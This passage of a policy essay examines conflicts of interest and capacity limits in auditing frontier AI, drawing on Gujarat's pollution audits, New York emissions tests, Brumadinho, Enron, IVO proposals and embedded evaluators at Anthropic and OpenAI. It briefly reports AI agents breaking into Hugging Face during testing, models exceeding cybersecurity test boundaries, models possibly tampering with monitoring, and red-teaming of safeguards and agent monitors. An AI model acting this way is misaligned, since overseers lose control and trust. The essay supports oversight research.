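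A certificate based on an immature standard shouldn't protect its holder from the law. A mistake in the standard can give buyers some misplaced confidence, but if the certificate also creates a legal presumption of compliance, the mistake limits what the authority that might have corrected it can do. Under EN 18286, a provider can already claim that presumption for its quality system, while the companion standard on risk is still a draft. The duties don't apply until December 2027, so CEN and CENELEC have about a year to finish the rest before the presumption starts to matter.

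## When the examined company chooses and pays its examiner

Even when the standard is sound, a certifier that needs the developer's business may pass an unsafe system. Under both the Illinois audit law and the White House Accord, developers choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. Most financial audits, product certificates and credit ratings work the same way, so the model's effects are fairly well documented.

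### What a strict report costs the examiner

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years, for a total of $10 million. The auditor then finds a serious weakness. If reporting it makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to switch to another firm, reporting it would cost the auditor $3 million on average, starting at the next renewal.

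The auditor loses by staying silent only if the weakness leads to a disaster and somebody traces it back to the audit. If the chance of that is 1%, speaking up makes financial sense only when the auditor stands to lose more than $300 million. Few audit firms have that much to lose, and if the firm went bankrupt, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

The numbers are invented, but they show where a reform could help. If the developer can't replace its auditor, the auditor loses nothing by being honest. If someone re-examines one in five audits and would notice the omission in any audit they re-examine, a $15 million penalty deters as well as a $300 million penalty did before.

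The Illinois ban on fees that depend on an audit's result solves only part of the problem, because a company there can still replace its auditor the next year for writing a critical report.

Fraud, such as inventing a measurement, is probably less common than a drift towards judgements that suit the client. An Illinois auditor must decide whether a developer has "substantially" complied with the rules, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether a late evaluation matters. The one who takes the client's view is more likely to keep the contract. After some years, the auditors still in business may be those who are sincerely lenient. Penalties for lying do little to correct an auditor who believes the report is accurate. Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making, and two colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible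 to stay impartial.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with this regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

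The old system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

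The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
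- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules. The results below therefore compare two groups of plants at the same time, rather than the same plants before and after the reform. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

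| Result late in the second year | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors had been making up figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

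The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them, as the 39% in the table shows. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come just from better auditors joining the scheme. Nor can it have come just from firms having more money, since they could have spent it on honest work for all their clients.

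About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall reduction depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

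The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was already willing to act on the worst results. An honest AI audit may achieve less if it goes to a board committee with no duty to act on it.

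The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would have worked alone. There is weaker evidence on two other parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, though something else may have changed at the same time. Re-checks also seem to have had a separate effect, since auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

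Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with re-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will skip some of it. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

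A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the first, but a second assessor of an AI model may have no such number for the model's risk. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may not have been long enough for the re-checkers to become friendly with the auditors.

### Competition between emissions testers

Competition among New York State's garages led to more lenient vehicle emissions tests, whereas supporters of private AI oversight hope that competition among verifiers will lead to better tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests conducted at 11,423 garages and other licensed facilities between 2007 and 2010.

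The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't undercut each other. Most of them also repaired cars, and repairs brought in far more than tests. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

A garage's pass rate was between 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one more car passed for every 100 that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were about six competitors.

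The study is observational, and areas with many garages may differ from areas with few, but several of its findings are hard to explain without leniency. Garages that tested only their own fleets, such as those of a police department or a utility, did not pass more cars when more garages were nearby. Nearly all the effect of competition was on cars from model year 2000 or earlier, which were easier to pass dishonestly because the test tolerated more missing data from their onboard computers. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to shop around after a failure, and competition made no clear difference to their results. New garages, which needed customers most, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

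New York's experience suggests that a fixed fee does little good if the customer can still choose the examiner. Official supervision didn't solve the problem either, even though the state made nearly 7,000 overt and undercover checks in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A test that left the mechanic less room to cheat did seem to help. AI assessors have much more discretion than a mechanic with a diagnostic computer, and they often work to vague standards.

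### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. The collapse killed 270 people, according to a statement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022). Brazilian reports often give the figure as 272, counting two unborn children.

Vale, which owned the mine, needed a declaration of stability from a specialist auditor twice a year, and without one it would have had to stop using the dam. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a certification company based in Munich, issued one four months before the collapse. TÜV SÜD is separate from TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants.

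The declaration relied on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the strength holding a dam in place divided by the force pushing it towards collapse, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. Experts Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3 for this type of collapse. If engineers overestimate a dam's strength by 10%, a calculated factor of 1.3 is really about 1.18 and the dam still stands, but a calculated 1.09 is really about 0.99, which is low enough for the dam to fail.

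State prosecutors say TÜV SÜD issued a false report despite knowing the risks. iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) describes internal emails from May 2018 that, in the prosecutors' reading, show that staff in Brazil and a manager in Germany knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. The prosecutors also say other certifiers had already pointed to risks at the dam. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), the victims' lawsuit cites documents from the same month in which employees warned that TÜV SÜD could lose its contracts with Vale if it refused.

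TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It argues that the dam was stable when its subsidiary signed, that the engineers followed Brazilian law and technical standards, and that government inspectors found no safety problem in November 2018. It also says that the German parent company took no part in issuing the declarations. If the prosecutors are right, this was fraud. But a certifier could also gradually come to accept a safety factor of 1.09 without fraud, since it is above 1 and an engineer under pressure can find reasons to think it is enough.

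In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two Brazilian municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court began hearing the company's engineers on 2 December 2026 and will probably rule in 2027, applying Brazilian law. It also plans to ask a geotechnical expert whether a safety factor of 1.09 was sufficient.

A separate criminal complaint in Germany against a TÜV SÜD manager may lapse because prosecutors have not brought charges in more than seven years. In June, Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho* that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was considering requests that could void the Brazilian criminal case.

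The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million (*SEC v. Vale S.A*, NYU SEED database) without admitting or denying the charges (*Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million*, Claims Journal, 2023).

A Brazilian court banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country, but almost eight years after the dam collapse, the Munich court still hasn't decided whether the company owes the victims anything. By contrast, refusing to sign in 2018 could have lost it Vale's business within months.

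### Credit ratings and Enron's auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to assess them. Keller Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to a more compliant one. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that supports the incentive explanation. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, which found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the bond market.

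Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it from consulting and other non-audit work. Earlier in 2001, Andersen had taken Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. A client can therefore get rid of a strict examiner without changing firms. Enron brought in a very small share of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had strong reason to protect its reputation, but the account was vital to the partners who ran it. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm was left. Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying another big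 accounting firm because so few remain. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed in 2022, its accountants paid a fine of only $745,000.

### Private verifiers for AI

Several current proposals would make private examiners central to AI regulation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), traces them to two people. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. The private bodies are usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

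Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand AI models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology and could revise their tests quickly. The ageing computation thresholds in state law give this argument some support.

By December 2026 the idea had got furthest in the states:

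| Place | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers | Bill introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Connecticut | Lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it | Multiyear pilot, enacted in spring 2026 |
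| California, SB 813 | Creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed IVOs | Signed in September 2026 |
| Virginia | Has a state commission study the IVO model | Study ordered |

LawAI's essay counts California's SB 813 as a failure, but it describes a different version from the voluntary tier that became law. The version in the essay would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited.

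LawAI's main objection is that developers would typically select and pay the IVO that certifies them. Scholl makes the same objection and compares IVOs to the rating agencies, which also had government approval. He adds that a business buying an AI system may see a lenient verifier as an advantage, because stricter checks could mean fewer features and most of the harm would fall on other people, whereas someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code. Scholl also notes that Fathom left out part of an earlier proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which would have let a private regulator penalise a developer without dropping it as a client.

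Legal benefits could make the conflict of interest worse. If a certificate helps a company in court, as in Connecticut, the company has more reason to look for an IVO that will grant one.

Fathom's answer is to let the state take away an IVO's licence if the developers it certifies fail to meet the safety goals. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the nonprofit also accepts much of the criticism. It says that AI assurance has no equivalent of the independence rules in financial auditing, and that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at the moment. Fathom wants codes of conduct, accreditation and clearer rules on who is liable when an approved system causes harm. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues in the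 same essay that accreditors should oversee the auditors to make sure they follow the rules.

These measures would help buyers find competent evaluators. They are less convincing as a cure for dependence, which persisted in Gujarat even though auditors were certified and in New York even though garages were licensed. Gujarat's regulator had long been able to strike off dishonest auditors, but reporting improved only after someone began repeating their measurements and the other changes were made. The threat of losing its licence is also a weak deterrent for an IVO if the state learns only after a catastrophe that the IVO was too lenient. Fathom's essay doesn't propose taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

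A market for frontier AI audits would also have very few customers. If an IVO has five equally large clients, losing one costs it a fifth of its income. Supporters could reply that a few well-known verifiers would have valuable reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but say recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight.

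### What could repair the incentives

The proposed repairs change different parts of the auditor's calculation, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Repair | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the examiner | The company can't replace a strict examiner | Strong in Gujarat, but only as part of a package |
| A common pool pays a fixed fee | The examiner's income doesn't depend on pleasing the client, and the fee covers the work | Same package; fixed prices alone did not prevent leniency in New York |
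| Somebody repeats a sample of the work | A lenient report is more likely to come to light, and sooner | Same package, with some weaker evidence of a separate effect |
| An official body oversees the examiners | Examiners can lose their licence or pay a fine | Mixed |
| Victims can sue the examiner | The examiner bears part of the harm | Slow and uncertain in practice |
| Developers must buy insurance | An insurer loses money if the checks are poor | Little for frontier AI |

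Assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a pooled fund deal with the conflict most directly, but both practices are very rare. In 2013, the audited party hired the auditor in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of. For AI, a state agency could choose from a list of approved IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers. The assignments would probably have to last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a complicated company works.

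Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition meant to make verifiers improve their tests. That's true if they compete for the developer's approval. But Gujarat's bonus made auditors compete on accuracy, and an agency could do the same by giving more work to the verifiers whose findings held up best when someone else repeated their tests. The agency would still need a way to measure accuracy, which is the main difficulty in AI.

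Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to oversee auditors. The board inspects accounting firms and can fine or ban them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined.

Some evidence suggests that the board's inspections work. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, could compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, he found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. But auditing still has serious problems. In 2023 the board's inspectors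 found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits reviewed, although the inspectors deliberately pick risky ones.

In theory, liability would give an examiner a reason to protect people outside the contract. The victims of the Brumadinho dam collapse have spent years trying to establish it, even though engineers can calculate a safety factor for a dam. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the opacity of frontier AI development makes it hard to verify safety claims and to establish who is liable for harm. But Fathom warns that open-ended liability may keep evaluators out of the market, which already has too few of them.

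LawAI prefers compulsory insurance. The developer would still pay the insurer and might still choose it, but an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the resulting damage from its own capital. *Insuring emerging risks* (LawAI, 2025) suggests linking premiums to safety standards and certification. The insurer would then want a strict certifier, since a lenient one would cost it money. Another LawAI essay compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street benefits because fewer houses burn.

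But the insurance has to be large compared with the possible harm. In the earlier example, a system has a 3% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and safeguards cost $100 million. An insurer that covered only $1 billion of the damage would expect to pay out $30 million, so it would have no financial reason to insist on the safeguards, whereas one that covered all $20 billion would expect to pay out $600 million and would insist on them. It isn't clear that any insurer would accept that much risk from one AI company.

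AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether their customers' claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk but not to verify their customers' security. A law that required AI developers to buy insurance would probably also have to give the insurer, or an auditor it chose, the right to inspect the models.

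## Too few independent reviewers, with too little time and access

METR takes no payment from the AI companies it reviews, so it has no fee to lose by writing a critical report. But it can still miss a dangerous model. Any review, however honest, is weaker if the reviewer is short of people who understand frontier models, money for salaries and computing power, time before the developer acts, or access to what the public can't see.

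### How an honest review falls short

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 test runs, and a tester can complete 200 runs a day. In 15 days, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. In three days, the chance is 45%. If three testers split those 200 daily runs for three days, each has an 18% chance. Together they still have a 45% chance, but only if they share their results, which confidentiality agreements may forbid.

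Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributes both problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios.

Money limits which tests anyone can build. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Buying the flaws for a test with only 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

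Giving reviewers more time with a finished model before release doesn't help if the danger comes earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests.

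### Who can do the work

METR has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). These figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Still, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

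CNBC put METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50 in October. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new funding.

| Reviewer | What it is | Size or current work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million in recent commitments |
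| Apollo Research | Evaluation company that studies whether models deceive or scheme | Six people at OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | US nonprofit | A six-week assessment at OpenAI, with about eight more weeks planned |
| AVERI | US nonprofit that develops audit methods | $7.5 million raised by its launch in January 2026, towards a planned staff of 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
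| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 |

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. If METR sent six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would need 36, or about three-quarters of its staff, and would have few left to build tests or investigate incidents. So far it has concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Updates* and *Featured Research* list at least ten reviews, evaluations and investigations of developers between March and early November 2026. Six covered only Anthropic, three covered only OpenAI, and one covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

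Developers have far more of the expertise than outside reviewers do. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Outside reviewers could recruit from these teams, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that departing staff often hold shares they can't sell for some time. Barring reviewers from owning such shares makes them more independent but leaves fewer people to recruit.

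Big consulting firms could supply people faster. In September, Anthropic and Accenture announced that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's $71 million. But Anthropic is paying for Accenture's contribution directly, so the largest new supply of reviewers has the conflict of interest that METR avoids. Anthropic acknowledged this and said that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources.

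METR also relies partly on frontier developers. It can't accept donations from their employees, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. If a developer stopped providing them, METR's tests would become much more expensive to run, though nobody's salary would be cut.

### What each level of access can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much readers can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage, who founded AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

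| Level | Access and length | What the auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal documents | Standard tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
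| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records, interviews with staff | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | The company has done no large training run that it kept from the auditors | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
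| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | The company is keeping an agreed limit even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

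An auditor at level 1 can truthfully report that a company's flagship product is well controlled while knowing nothing about a riskier model that only its employees use. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". More tests of the flagship wouldn't solve this, because the auditor has to know that the other model exists. At level 2, the auditor checks records of how the company divides its computing power, which might reveal the model. Only at level 3 could an auditor say with much confidence that no such model exists.

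Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most assessors had not reached even level 1. Most had only the access of an ordinary user, and a few got early or privileged access. Each assessment covered a single point in time, and usually examined a model, seldom the company's practices. Confidential contracts set the terms, and developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits.

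This makes it hard to compare developers by how many testers they invite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Ten testers with three days each would add to that diversity, but perhaps none of them would get past level 1.

### Faults that outsiders found

Even short reviews have led developers to fix flaws. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American government institutes, which OpenAI and Anthropic both described in September 2025. OpenAI wrote that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards against biological misuse on ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and that some led to engineering fixes. The American testers found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of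 the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already public. Anthropic said that testers of its prototype safeguards had found a way around them that worked for a wide range of harmful requests, and that it had restructured the safeguards as a result.

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

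The companies wrote some of these accounts and had a reason to publish the successes. Even so, one or two people found serious weaknesses within weeks in systems that much larger teams had built. This makes a good case for outside review and suggests that more reviewers would find more weaknesses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly made the same promise. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, ask employees questions and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

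Anthropic has so far gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain other narrow categories only, including details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

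METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier see less than METR does but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees no published result from such a review can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or Anthropic refused permission.

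On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, on terms that vary. It promised them "deep access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this includes source code, training data and conversations with researchers when the work requires them.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for cuts of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
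| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not announced in detail |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack and can talk only to some employees, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The METR agreement is narrower than METR wanted, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit proposes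 examining a developer's internal incidents and whether training might hide signs of worse problems.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is a reasonable protection against gossip, but it also means a worried employee's account might reach the public only if OpenAI confirms it.

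OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and longer ones may follow. The current agreements already give evaluators more access than most had in 2025. The disappointment comes from comparing them with a voluntary OpenAI pledge that nobody outside the company can enforce.

Reviewers and developers have agreed on workable terms for publication before. For a joint assessment in February and March 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of four companies. Each company could then decide which of its secrets the public report disclosed, but had no editorial control over the conclusions. A reviewer can also say how much it relied on secret evidence. For its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR listed what it had seen, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

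### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which the company let METR's team work from its offices for six days.

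OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described publicly, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what the information was.

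The researchers dispute this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

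The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* complicates both accounts. OpenAI was looking for the source of a press report about the design of its models. Its investigators suspected that the three had leaked secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for the Hugging Face inquiry, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a messaging app. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says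 she did so by mistake and reported it at once, and that she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company can have good reason to dismiss employees who leak its designs, but it can also use a leak inquiry to get rid of critics. The effect on reviews is the same either way. Korbak and Balesni say former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups, and an employee who doesn't know which conversations are safe will probably avoid them all. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also protect an honest company, which could show which rule an employee had broken.

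### Why developers limit access

Developers' caution about giving outsiders access is partly justified. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went outside the boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Testers sometimes need a model with weaker safeguards to see everything it can do, and a small organisation may not be able to contain such a model. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can assess models both rigorously and securely. A reviewer therefore has to spend some of its limited money and staff time on security before a developer will trust it with secrets.

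Better technology could ease the conflict. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a pilot between AVERI and Google DeepMind in which the company could not see the evaluator's test questions, so it couldn't train its model on them. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute used sealed computing environments to protect both the model and the tests. That trial involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

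### When Europe made its examiners stricter

When regulators raise standards for reviewers faster than qualified reviewers appear, the number of reviewers can fall, as it did for medical devices in the European Union. After the PIP breast-implant scandal, officials from several countries and the European Commission began in 2013 to jointly inspect the reviewers, known as notified bodies. Some lost or gave up their designations, and the number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 by 2017.

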